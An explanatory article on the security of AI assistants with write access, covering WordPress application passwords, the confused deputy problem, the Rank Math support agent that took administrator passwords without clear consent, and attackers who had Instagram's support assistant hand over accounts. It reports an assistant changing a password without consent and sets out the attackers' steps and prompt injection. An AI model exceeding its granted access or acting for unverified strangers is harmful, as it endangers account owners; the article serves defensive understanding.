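# Security risks of AI assistants with write access to websites and user accounts

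## What does it mean for an AI assistant to have write access?

An AI assistant has write access when it can change data, settings or permissions in another system, not just read them. The language model at its core only takes in and produces text, so write access comes from the software around it. The maker of a website editor, mail service or shop gives the assistant functions to call, some of which edit a page, send a message or reset a password. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling other software's functions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such functions, or "tools", that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

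A phone app that posts photos to a blog has write access, but it does the same thing each time the user clicks, while an AI assistant derives its next step from ordinary language. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), describes a button click as a clear and auditable grant of intent. A typed request or a forwarded email thread is not, so the software has to infer how much authority the user meant to give.

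### From a sentence to a changed page

WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, is a convenient example because it publicly documents each step of the process. Suppose the owner of a WordPress site types "change the titles of these pages" into an assistant. The application that shows the chat window sends this sentence to the model, together with a list of tools and a description of the input each one takes. The model returns a structured request that contains the name of a tool and the values to fill in. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then produce another request, and the loop continues until it produces an answer instead.

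WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) describes an official adapter for sites that use MCP. The adapter has three general tools. One lists the functions that the site offers, one describes a chosen function, and one executes it. Site and plugin developers write each function's permission check and the code that does the work. The post warns them not to use a check that always passes for destructive operations such as deleting content.

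The chain ends with a web request to the site's server. In a minimal example from WordPress' *Authentication* guide, the request goes to the address of post number 1 and carries the new title "Hello Moon". It also includes proof of who is asking. A signed-in browser sends a cookie and a short code called a nonce, which stops other websites from using the cookie to trigger actions the user never intended. If the nonce is missing, WordPress treats the request as anonymous even when the user has logged in. An outside program can send a username and a special password instead. WordPress then identifies the user, checks that this user may edit the post, and saves the title.

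The server receives an address, a title and a credential, which is any secret that proves who is making the request, but it doesn't receive the owner's instruction. Suppose the owner meant three drafts by "these pages", and the model sends requests to change thirty published pages. The server accepts all thirty because the owner has the right to edit them. Surapani and colleagues ask whether the right person authorised this particular action, within the limits they intended. The server would need to answer that question, but a credential can't settle it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It leaves the design of the screen to each application, so the application's developer determines whether anyone sees the thirty page names before the change.

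### What the server does check

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. A system can authenticate users correctly but fail to check their authorisation, as a flaw in All in One SEO showed. This WordPress plugin runs on more than three million sites and keeps a single site-wide credential for its AI features. According to Search Engine Journal's *All In One SEO WordPress Vulnerability Affects Over 3 Million Sites*, the plugin had an address that reported the site's remaining AI credits without checking whether the user was allowed to see that data. Any logged-in contributor, one of the lowest roles on a WordPress site, could therefore fetch the credential.

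Credentials differ mostly in how long they last and how much they permit. When a person signs in, the site opens a session and gives the browser a cookie, which it accepts in place of the password until the session ends. A token is a credential that a system issues to a program, often with a time limit and a stated limit on what it permits, called its scope. An MCP server can list only the tools that a token's scope allows, so an assistant with a narrow token doesn't see the others.

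A standing credential stays valid until someone revokes it. WordPress's *Application Passwords* guide describes one type, a password that belongs to one user account and is meant for programs. It doesn't work in the normal login form. The site shows it once, when it is created, and then stores only a hashed version. The user can revoke it without changing the main password. Until then, anyone who has a copy can act with that user's rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems in which AI agents pass work to one another, lists the theft of a credential and its reuse from a different place among the main threats.

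Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs. An assistant that edits titles needs the right to edit posts but doesn't need access to user accounts. The WordPress Developer Blog recommends a dedicated user with limited capabilities for MCP connections, but the sample configurations on the same page sign in as an administrator. A reader who copies them gives the site's most powerful role to a program that may only need to edit titles. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST, the US standards institute, that current practice in AI frequently violates foundational security principles. The foundation promotes identity standards, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the WordPress samples are a small example of the problem it describes.

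### Where the authority comes from

An assistant can get its authority from the user's signed-in session, a credential the user delegates to it, or the vendor's own privileged account. This source determines how much a mistake can affect and who can stop it.

An assistant that operates the user's browser works inside the user's session. It can do whatever the user could do by clicking, and its clicks look like the user's own to the website. South warns that such assistants bypass the controls companies build into their APIs, so even carefully limited permission scopes don't restrict them. The user can cut off access by signing out or shutting the assistant down. The website usually can't block the assistant without also blocking the user, because it has a record only of the user.

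Delegation means that a user grants part of their authority to a program that remains identifiable as separate from them, so that, at least in principle, both parties are on record. When the program simply passes for the user, South calls this impersonation. An application password falls between the two. The user's profile page lists it by name, with the time and network address of its last use, and the user or an administrator can revoke it there. But it gives the program all of the user's rights, and the site carries out the program's requests as that user. A dedicated low-privilege account brings the arrangement closer to delegation.

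A company's support assistant may need to look up and repair any customer's account, so the company runs it under its own privileged account, which has rights over all of them. Only the vendor can revoke this access, which customers never granted and won't find listed in their settings. The server checks whether the vendor's account has permission, and it does no matter who is typing in the chat. Another part of the system must therefore verify that the person asking for a new password owns the account.

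### Changes that outlast the conversation

Revocation ends the assistant's own access. It does nothing about access that the assistant has created for someone else in the meantime.

If an assistant enters a wrong title, someone who notices can restore the old one, and the error gives nobody any power over the site in the meantime. But if the assistant creates an application password for the site's administrator, that password still works after the conversation ends and the owner disconnects the assistant. Changing the main password doesn't help either, because a WordPress password reset leaves application passwords in force, as *How to Revoke WP Application Passwords* (Taylor, 2026) points out. Taylor sells a tool that removes them in one click, but the claim fits WordPress's own account of the two as separate credentials.

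A new administrator is even harder to get rid of, because that account has its own password and can be used to create application passwords on other users' profiles. A new recovery address, where a service emails password-reset links, can let anyone who reads that mailbox take over the whole account by setting a new password and locking the owner out.

A workable test for whether a change is ordinary is to ask whether, once the owner has ended the session and revoked the assistant's credential, anyone could still do something they couldn't do before. If nobody could, the change was ordinary. Ordinary changes can still do serious damage, such as when an assistant deletes a shop's product pages, but the damage stops growing when the assistant stops.

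A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it can change who has access to an account. A tool that updates a user's profile might change a display name in one call and the recovery address in the next. A WordPress plugin can create application passwords, so a tool that installs plugins can also open up access, even though installing one sounds like routine maintenance.

### The confused deputy

Programs with more authority than the people they serve caused security problems long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so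 that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Nobody had forged a credential, and every check worked as designed. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could refuse any file in that directory, but somebody with proper access might have a good reason to name one. It could refuse only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed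 more than two. Hardy instead proposed the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

A support assistant that runs on the vendor's account is in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the condition down. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy arises when the agent accesses a target for which

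$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}.$$

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work. The agent answers the question using its own rights when it should have used the employee's.

Language models add a second way to confuse a deputy, called prompt injection, in which an assistant follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. He explains that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions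 and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so designers can only make an attack less likely and limit the attack's effects.

Writers on AI security use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for both situations, which can mislead. In the salary example, the person in the chat lacks the right, whereas in prompt injection the user usually has it and whoever wrote the hidden text doesn't. *Delegation Without Trust* is describing the injection case when it defines a confused deputy with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

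### Four routes to failure

Write access goes wrong by four main routes, and on each of them the server may receive a perfectly valid credential.

The vendor may take access without asking. A rival developer accused Rank Math, another WordPress plugin, of doing this. The plugin's help page created an application password and sent it to the owning company's servers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Rank Math WordPress Plugin Accused Of Secretly Taking Admin Access* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Rank Math SEO Plugin Pauses Controversial Feature. Says It Will Return* (2026) reports that the vendor conceded that its consent process was not explicit, paused the feature and said that its agent could only read.

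The assistant can also treat a stranger as the account's owner, as Instagram's support assistant did. This is a particular danger when the assistant acts through the vendor's privileged account, because someone with a convincing story can then get it to act without logging in.

Hostile text can steer an assistant even when its user is genuine and its access is legitimate. The attacker only needs to put text where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page, a comment or an email, and doesn't need an account on the system.

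Sometimes an assistant oversteps without an attacker's involvement. Kumari (2026), in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, describes a report by the news site The Information about Hatch, an assistant that Meta was testing with its employees. In August, one employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent. Kumari mentions no attacker.

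## How did a help page come to create an administrator's key?

Rank Math is a WordPress plugin for search engine optimisation (SEO), which means helping pages rank well in search results. More than four million websites use it, according to *Rank Math SEO*, its page in the WordPress.org plugin directory. On 26 August 2026 its developer released version 1.0.277, which added an AI support agent to the plugin's help page. Within days Sybre Waaijer, developer of the competing plugin The SEO Framework, accused the company of taking access to websites without asking. If he is right, an administrator who only wanted to look something up gave an outside company a key to the whole site.

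### What the key can do

WordPress introduced application passwords in version 5.6, and the code that manages them, *WP_Application_Passwords*, sets their length at 24 characters. WordPress picks each character at random from 62 letters and digits, so the number of possible passwords is

$$62^{24} \approx 10^{43}.$$

Nobody is going to guess one. What matters is who has a copy.

The site's hash comes from a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. When a program signs in, WordPress repeats the calculation on the password it receives and compares the results. Someone who steals the site's database therefore can't sign in with what it contains. But the program has to send the real password with every request, so whoever runs it needs a readable copy, which the hash doesn't protect.

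WordPress stores each password without an expiry date. PublishPress' *Keep WordPress Safe When Using Application Passwords and AI Tools* explains that an AI tool with an administrator's password can do everything the administrator can. It can therefore install plugins, delete any page and add other administrators.

### How WordPress asks first

WordPress has a screen for granting this kind of access. An outside program sends the user's browser to that screen on the user's own site, along with the program's name and an address to return to. WordPress makes the user log in if necessary, then shows which program is requesting access, with buttons to approve or reject the request. It creates the password only after the user approves.

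After approval, the screen can expose the password because WordPress sends the browser back to the program with the username and new password at the end of the web address. Encryption protects the address as it crosses the internet, but browsers save addresses in their history and servers often log them. Ticket 65110 in the public tracker for WordPress's core code concerns passwords passed in web addresses.

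A plugin's code already runs inside WordPress, so it can create an application password without the user opening the screen or clicking anything. The developer reference *class WP_Application_Passwords {}* lists the function for this. The plugin calls it with a user's ID number and a name for the password, and gets the readable password back.

WordPress couldn't easily close this route. Plugins can write to the site's database, so even if WordPress removed the function, a determined developer could write a plugin that adds the record directly. Whether a plugin requests permission first therefore depends on its developer and on the rules of the directory that distributes it.

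### Waaijer's account

According to Waaijer's report, which Search Engine Journal quotes at length, the process starts when an administrator opens "Help & Support" on a site connected to a rankmath.com account, which can be a free one. The plugin immediately creates an application password for that administrator and sends it to servers belonging to group.one, which owns Rank Math. Waaijer says group.one's AI agent can then act on the site on the administrator's behalf.

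He also named the file responsible:

`vendor/groupone/wap-client/includes/class-app-password-manager.php`

A folder called "vendor" usually holds components that developers bring in from elsewhere. The path therefore suggests that group.one built a shared component and Rank Math included it, but it can't show who decided to use the component this way.

The help page displayed a "Terms & Conditions" box, but according to Waaijer, the transfer began before the box appeared, so an administrator who declined the terms would have been too late to prevent it. Closing the page did not revoke the password, and the plugin had no setting to turn the agent off. The password was listed on the administrator's profile as "WAP – Rank Math Support Agent", and anyone who knew to look there could revoke it.

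"Backdoor" is an awkward word for this, because a secret entrance wouldn't normally be labeled with the company's name. But the label appeared on a page that an administrator had no particular reason to visit, and by then the password had left the site. Waaijer wrote that he had used the word for something similar in the past, but this time he left readers to decide.

Waaijer competes with Rank Math and gains if its users leave, but his claims were easy to check because the plugin is open source and he said where to look. Rank Math later accepted his central point, that the agent relied on application passwords and that the company hadn't asked for permission clearly enough. Waaijer is still the only source for the exact order of the transfer and the terms box, since Search Engine Journal didn't describe a test of its own. *Rank Math is accused of creating an admin level WordPress Application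 Password* (Fernandez, 2026) repeats the details from Search Engine Journal's article, so it isn't a second confirmation.

Some supporting evidence comes from people who weren't investigating Rank Math. Magnet's *Your Help Tab Issued An Admin Key*, a marketing newsletter article, relays the plugin's changelogs. The entry for version 1.0.277 describes a Support Agent that answers questions from inside the plugin. A day later, version 1.0.277.1 fixed a false warning that the assistant needed HTTPS, an encrypted web connection. The warning had appeared on every administration page when another plugin had disabled application passwords.

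A user called opalcomp described such a warning on the WordPress.org support forum. The warning said that a "WAP AI Assistant" needed HTTPS to use application passwords, although the site already used HTTPS, and opalcomp couldn't tell where it came from. A support worker from Wordfence, a security plugin, replied that Wordfence disables application passwords by default. In another thread, bryanhiggs reported that the same warning had disappeared by itself. Neither thread establishes which plugin was responsible. opalcomp's site ran WP Rocket, a site-speed plugin that group.one also owns, and the post doesn't mention Rank Math. But the warning closely matches the fault in the changelog, and it shows that site owners were encountering software that needed an application password and that they couldn't identify.

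Rank Math is used on four million sites, but the number affected is probably much lower. A site was affected only if it had the new version, a connected account and working application passwords, and an administrator opened the help page. Wordfence's default setting would have prevented the password from being created on some sites that met all the other conditions. Search Engine Journal does not report how many passwords Rank Math created.

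### Rank Math's four assurances

Rank Math paused the Support Agent and apologised for how it had asked for access. In a blog post quoted by Search Engine Journal, the company wrote that users "should be told clearly and directly what is happening" when an agent gets permission to create an application password. It promised that the agent would return with a plain-language request that users see before any password exists. It also said the agent was the first part of a larger plan for AI agents that act on a site within the permissions users give them.

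The company said the feature was secure because the credentials were encrypted, Rank Math didn't store them on its side, and the agent could only read and had no more rights than the current user.

Search Engine Journal doesn't specify whether Rank Math meant encryption during the transfer, in storage or both. In every case, the agent has to decrypt the password before it can sign in, because WordPress logins require the readable password. Encryption would protect the password from someone who intercepted the transfer or stole a stored file without its key, but not from an intruder who controlled the systems that decrypt it. It also wouldn't limit what group.one itself could do with the password.

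The claim that Rank Math didn't keep the credentials is harder to interpret. The password had no expiry date, but WordPress stored only a hash of it, which can't be turned back into the password. If group.one also discarded its copy, the password became useless to the agent as soon as the conversation ended, and the plugin could have revoked it then without losing anything. Alternatively, the plugin may have kept an encrypted copy on the site and sent it again for each conversation. That would fit the company's statement, but it would also have left a recoverable copy on the site, which an intruder might have been able to use.

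A site owner could investigate the second possibility by reading the plugin's code and database entries, but could not inspect group.one's servers, including their logs, backups and temporary files. An independent auditor could, but Search Engine Journal mentions no audit. The storage claim may well be true, but it remains a vendor's statement about its own systems.

The assurance that the agent has no greater rights than its user is the easiest to accept, since WordPress ties each application password to a user and checks that user's rights. It also confirms Waaijer's complaint. An administrator already has the highest role on an ordinary WordPress site, so this limit prevents very little when the user is an administrator.

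The assurance also depends on every function in the plugin checking those rights, and one of Rank Math's didn't. WPScan's *Rank Math SEO < 1.0.277* (2026) describes a flaw in an "ability", WordPress's name for a function that a site offers to AI assistants and other software. This ability automatically fixed SEO problems but didn't check whether the user had the right to change the settings involved, so an editor could change site-wide settings that WordPress reserves for administrators. Rank Math fixed the flaw in version 1.0.277, which also introduced the Support Agent. WPScan doesn't connect the two, and the fix came before Waaijer's report.

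Rank Math said that the agent couldn't modify a site, but the application password allowed changes. WordPress has no read-only application passwords, so the limit must have come from the software around the model, either in the plugin or on group.one's servers.

Offering the model only functions that read is useful because the model then has no function for making changes if it misunderstands a question or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a page. But this limit would not stop anyone who obtained the password from sending requests directly to WordPress. group.one could also have given the agent more functions later without needing a new password from the user. That possibility is realistic because the company plans to have agents that take actions, although it said those agents would need permission.

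According to Magnet, the changelog for 1.0.277 lists new abilities for AI assistants to configure Rank Math's settings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the read-only claim, because it doesn't show that the Support Agent had access to those abilities. They may have been meant for other assistants that a user connects.

An owner can partly check what the agent did by looking in the web server's access log, which may show requests from the network address that WordPress recorded for the password's last use. WordPress's own programming interface generally uses GET requests to read data and other types to change it, so a log with only GET requests from that address would support Rank Math's claim. The check is less useful if the agent connected through MCP, which sends POST requests even to read data. A log with no sign of changes also covers only one site, and it doesn't prevent whoever holds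 the password from making changes later.

Reading can also do harm, because an administrator's account gives access to unpublished drafts, private pages and other users' email addresses. Someone who asks how to set up a sitemap probably doesn't expect to share all of that with the company that answers.

### Didn't the plugin already have full access?

Rank Math could have made a stronger defence by pointing out that a WordPress plugin's code can already read the database, change pages and create administrators. Anyone who installs Rank Math trusts the company with these powers, so it's fair to ask what an extra password adds.

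It adds a way to use those powers from somewhere else. WordPress.org distributes the free plugin's code publicly, which is how Waaijer could find the new file. To change how the plugin itself behaves, Rank Math generally has to publish another version, which outsiders can compare with the old one. But a company that holds an administrator's password can change what it does on its own servers without publishing anything. The password can also leak from one more place, and a thief who finds it there doesn't need to tamper with the plugin.

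In October, attackers exploited Rank Math's relationship with its customers. *Rank Math PRO WordPress Plugin Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers put malware into packages of version 3.0.123 of the paid plugin. Search Engine Journal's *When The Wordpress Plugin Update Is The Security Risk* gives the affected period as 20:02 UTC on 15 October to 07:12 UTC on 16 October. Rank Math had first released 3.0.123 on 7 October, so site owners could not tell from the version number alone whether their copy had the malware. Wordfence rated the severity of the compromise 9.8 out of 10.

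The malware could rebuild its backdoor each time someone loaded a page, according to IT-Administrator's *Schadcode in WordPress-Erweiterung Rank Math PRO*. Signs of infection included unfamiliar administrator accounts with names beginning "wpsupport_". Rank Math told site owners who had activated an affected copy to assume that the attackers had every secret the site could reach, and to replace all those secrets. Its notice didn't explain how the malware got into the packages. The free plugin from WordPress.org was unaffected, and none of these reports links the attack to the Support Agent.

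The October attack shows that a customer can lose a whole site through an update without any application password, as a defender of Rank Math might point out. But it also shows why an owner might not want to rely on the company's word that it handles credentials securely. If group.one's systems did keep readable passwords, an intruder there could reach sites whose owners hadn't installed an infected update.

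The plugin's record of ordinary security flaws is weaker evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Math SEO WordPress Plugin Hit By 16 Vulnerabilities In 2026* compares Rank Math's sixteen flaws with four in the free version of Yoast SEO, a major competitor. Two of Rank Math's flaws could have let people with low-level accounts run their own code on the server. But the count partly reflects how hard researchers looked, and it covers programming mistakes, whereas the Support Agent's password came from a feature that worked as its developers had built it.

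### What a leaked key allows

A flaw in another plugin, AI Engine, shows what could happen if a key like this became public. AI Engine connects WordPress sites to AI models and had more than 100,000 installations when Wordfence described the flaw in November 2025. The plugin let AI assistants manage a site through MCP if they presented a secret token.

Some assistants couldn't send the token in the usual way, so AI Engine had an option called "No-Auth URL" that put the token in the web address instead. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses at which a site accepts requests from programs, and AI Engine didn't exclude this address from it. On sites that used the option, anyone could open the index without an account and read the token.

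An attacker could then connect as the owner's assistant and call the same tools. One of these tools changed user accounts, so an attacker who had an ordinary account could make it an administrator's. The attacker could then install plugins or rewrite pages, and would still be an administrator after the owner replaced the token. The option was off by default, so many installations were safe. AI Engine's developer fixed the flaw in version 3.1.4 in October 2025, but an attacker who had already copied a token could still use it until the owner replaced it.

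All in One SEO, the plugin that let low-level users fetch its AI token, had a much less dangerous leak. As Search Engine Journal explains, that token gave access to the vendor's AI service. A thief could have used up the site's credits by generating text, but couldn't have signed in to the site with the token.

The application password from Rank Math's help page was more like AI Engine's token, because the website itself accepted it. But AI Engine showed its token to the public, whereas Rank Math, according to Waaijer, sent the password to one company. There is no evidence that the password went any further.

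### Did Rank Math break WordPress.org's rules?

Guideline 7 of the WordPress.org plugin directory forbids plugins from contacting external servers without "explicit and authorized consent". Under the same guideline, developers should also document how they collect and use data. The guideline's heading is about tracking users, but its text covers any contact with an outside server, including sending a password to group.one.

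Rank Math can argue that users had already agreed to some contact with its servers, because the Support Agent worked only on sites with a connected Rank Math account. The guideline lists registration with a service as a common way to get consent. It also exempts plugins that depend on an online service, on the grounds that users consent when they install, register and configure them.

But the company gave users different reasons for connecting an account. On the plugin's directory page, *Rank Math SEO*, it tells them they need a free account only for keyword suggestions and an analysis of their site. It also lists what it sends when they connect: the site's address, a username and a key for Rank Math's own service. Someone who agreed to that to get keyword suggestions hadn't explicitly agreed to give group.one an administrator's password. The terms box couldn't provide that consent if, as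 Waaijer says, the transfer started before the box appeared.

On the available evidence, the Support Agent broke guideline 7. The company came very close to conceding this when it admitted that its consent process wasn't explicit, because the guideline itself uses the word "explicit". Even if the directory had no such rule, there would still be the question of what users must know before they can consent to an assistant's access.

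It's less clear whether Rank Math also failed to document the transfer. In a section of the directory page, Rank Math promises "full disclosure" of every external service the plugin uses. In September that section described the keyword service, the site analysis and several others in detail but had no entry for the Support Agent. Rank Math had paused the agent by then, so the missing entry doesn't show whether the page listed it in August.

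WordPress.org decides how to enforce its guidelines. Fernandez noted on 31 August that Search Engine Journal had reported no ruling from the plugin review team. The directory still offered Rank Math in September, including version 1.0.278, which lets users connect AI assistants through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. The plugin's continued listing doesn't mean that WordPress.org found the Support Agent acceptable.

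### The passwords that remained

Neither Waaijer nor Search Engine Journal reported that anyone had misused one of the passwords. Some users were angry enough to leave, and one claimed that a long complaint thread disappeared from the plugin's forum, presumably because Rank Math deleted it. Fernandez points out that moderators may remove threads for other reasons. Even if the accusation is true, it concerns how the company treated criticism and isn't evidence that any site was attacked.

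The absence of reports is only modestly reassuring, because misuse would be hard to notice. If an intruder edited a page with one of these passwords, the page would show the administrator's name. WordPress records only the date and network address of each password's last use, and it updates them at most once a day. An intruder who used the password in the morning might not appear in that record if the Support Agent had already used it the night before. Server logs contain more, but many hosting companies delete them after a few weeks.

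Pausing the agent could stop the help page from creating new passwords, but it didn't cancel the existing ones. WordPress has a function for deleting an application password, and the plugin gave its passwords a recognisable name, so Rank Math could have released an update that found and removed them. Search Engine Journal reported no such plan. The changelog for version 1.0.278 on *Rank Math SEO* lists seven changes, none of which removes passwords.

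Site owners therefore had to check for themselves. Waaijer told them to open the application passwords section of their WordPress profile and revoke every password whose name starts with "WAP –". Fernandez adds that each administrator has a separate list, so every administrator's profile needs checking, including those of former staff and outside developers. He advises against going back to an older version of the plugin, since 1.0.277 also fixed about a dozen security holes. Removing the plugin may not help either, because WordPress stores the passwords with its own user data and they stay there unless the plugin deletes them when it is uninstalled.

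Magnet recommends taking a screenshot of the empty list after revoking the passwords. A screenshot taken before would be more useful, because when WordPress deletes a password it also deletes the date and IP address of its last use, which an owner who later suspects an intrusion will want.

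## How did a support assistant give accounts to strangers?

Rank Math's plugin created a key for an administrator who had already logged in. Instagram's support assistant had to help people who couldn't log in, so it couldn't use a login to confirm who they were. Meta, which owns Instagram, let the assistant start password resets anyway. In spring 2026, attackers used the assistant to take over other people's accounts.

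Meta had an understandable reason to automate account support. Getting back into a locked Instagram account could take weeks of messages to an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). In March, Meta announced AI support for every Facebook and Instagram account, including password resets. Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on the product page, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta also said it was rigorously testing these systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

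### From a chat to someone else's account

Attackers shared videos of their method on Telegram, a messaging service. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker first used a VPN to make their internet traffic appear to come from near the account owner's home. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

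The code proved only that someone could read mail at the address they had just typed in, which a thief could do as easily as the owner. It would have been evidence of ownership if the assistant had sent it to an address already on the account.

Location is also weak evidence of identity, since many people's home towns are public. Meta wrote in December that its systems recognised people's usual devices and "familiar locations better than ever", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. That may explain why the attackers needed a VPN.

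Meta explained the failure in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The assistant was part of High Touch Support, a recovery system that could send reset links to locked-out users. The system should have rejected any request in which the supplied address did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the supplied address anyway.

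### How many accounts did attackers enter?

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the listing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later.

In its letter, Meta calls its count an upper bound. It counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no second check at login, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners, since the tool was meant to help them. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote "at least 20,225", which wrongly presents Meta's count as a minimum.

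Internal Meta documents seen by New York Times reporters put the number of attacked accounts higher, at more than 34,000. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that attackers breached 20,000 of those accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The other 14,000 or so may include accounts where an attacker reset the password but couldn't get past a second check, though Isaac and Tan don't explain the difference. If so, 20,225 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of accounts attackers entered, but it undercounts the accounts they attacked.

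An intruder could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and might have reached linked services. Meta said it didn't know what, if anything, the attackers had looked at. Some attackers wanted the usernames themselves, because short ones can sell for six-figure sums, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

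Other intruders wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The internal documents list the official's account among those affected, according to Isaac and Tan. It is less certain that the Obama account was hacked this way. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the intruders used this method.

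### Meta's response, and the takeovers that followed

Meta told regulators that it had disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It also made potentially affected users authenticate again and told them to change their passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users.

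Meta told regulators that it had disabled the tool, but the internal documents describe a narrower response. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta agreed to pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and to leave its other products and entry points available. Both accounts can be true if that experiment was the only way to reach the faulty code. Otherwise, Meta overstated what it had done.

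Sources disagree about when Meta fixed the flaw. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May, while Meta wrote in its letter that both the discovery and the shutdown happened on Sunday 31 May. Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The Sunday date has better support because a Meta lawyer signed the letter, and The Decoder doesn't name a source for its date. If Meta made even a partial fix on Friday, it knew about the flaw two days before the discovery date it gave regulators.

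On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said that someone had changed her main account's password again after the announcement. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* quotes a claim by Telegram users that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and left the functions behind it open to anyone who could call them with a script. The article reports no independent test of this claim.

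Some of Tuesday's reports may have come from people who only then noticed a weekend takeover. Meta was also sending password-reset emails, which could have alarmed users whose accounts were safe. Neither explanation fits Wong's report of a changed password very well. But attackers may have had a second method, since The Decoder relays a claim about one that used Facebook's recovery process. The reports are good evidence that takeovers continued after the announcement, but they don't establish that the original flaw was still open.

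The start of the abuse is also uncertain. The Decoder and Engadget relay reports that Telegram users had been discussing the method since March, weeks before 17 April, the breach date in Maine's listing. The March messages don't prove earlier takeovers, because people can discuss a method before anyone uses it successfully. Meta doesn't explain in its letter how it determined the April date, which is best treated as the start of the abuse Meta has acknowledged.

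### Did a second factor protect people?

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, so a new password alone isn't enough. Meta said attackers could log in only where the owner hadn't turned 2FA on. The attackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with 2FA, according to Krebs on Security. They had no interest in protecting Meta, and would have had reason to boast if their method had defeated 2FA.

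Engadget and The Decoder nevertheless reported that the method got past 2FA. Wong said she had lost a secondary account with 2FA on, and CPO Magazine mentions other victims who said the same. Meta's total doesn't show whether the method got past 2FA, because Meta excluded accounts that had it on.

Some of these owners may have found that their old password no longer worked and assumed that an intruder had got in, when the attacker was stuck at the second step. That wouldn't explain a case like Wong's if she really lost control of the account. Most likely, 2FA stopped the method shown in the videos, and the remaining cases involved a different method or an exception that Meta hasn't described.

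### Who or what was at fault?

Meta told regulators that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Stone said that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Outside commentators mostly blamed the assistant. In a Reuters article republished by Inside Retail, experts linked the attack to prompt injection. The Decoder called it both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. In the blog post *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the attack barely qualified as prompt injection and advised companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in a single step.

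Willison is right that "prompt injection" is a poor label for this attack, because the attacker was the assistant's own user and made the request openly. "Confused deputy" fits better, because the assistant had the ability to change the account and did so for an attacker who had no right to change it.

This diagnosis is compatible with Meta's explanation, because a missing check behind the assistant is what lets a confused deputy do harm. The claim about a separate code path comes only from Meta, since outsiders could see only the chat. But the videos are consistent with it, because they show a plain request working without an elaborate story or trick wording, as one would expect if the software never compared the addresses.

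Meta's defence of the tool is less convincing. If "the tool" includes the code that sent the links, it plainly didn't work properly. If Meta means only the chat, it passed on requests as designed, but that design let people request account changes without logging in. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That seems a fair description of a decision people at Meta made, wherever the bug was.

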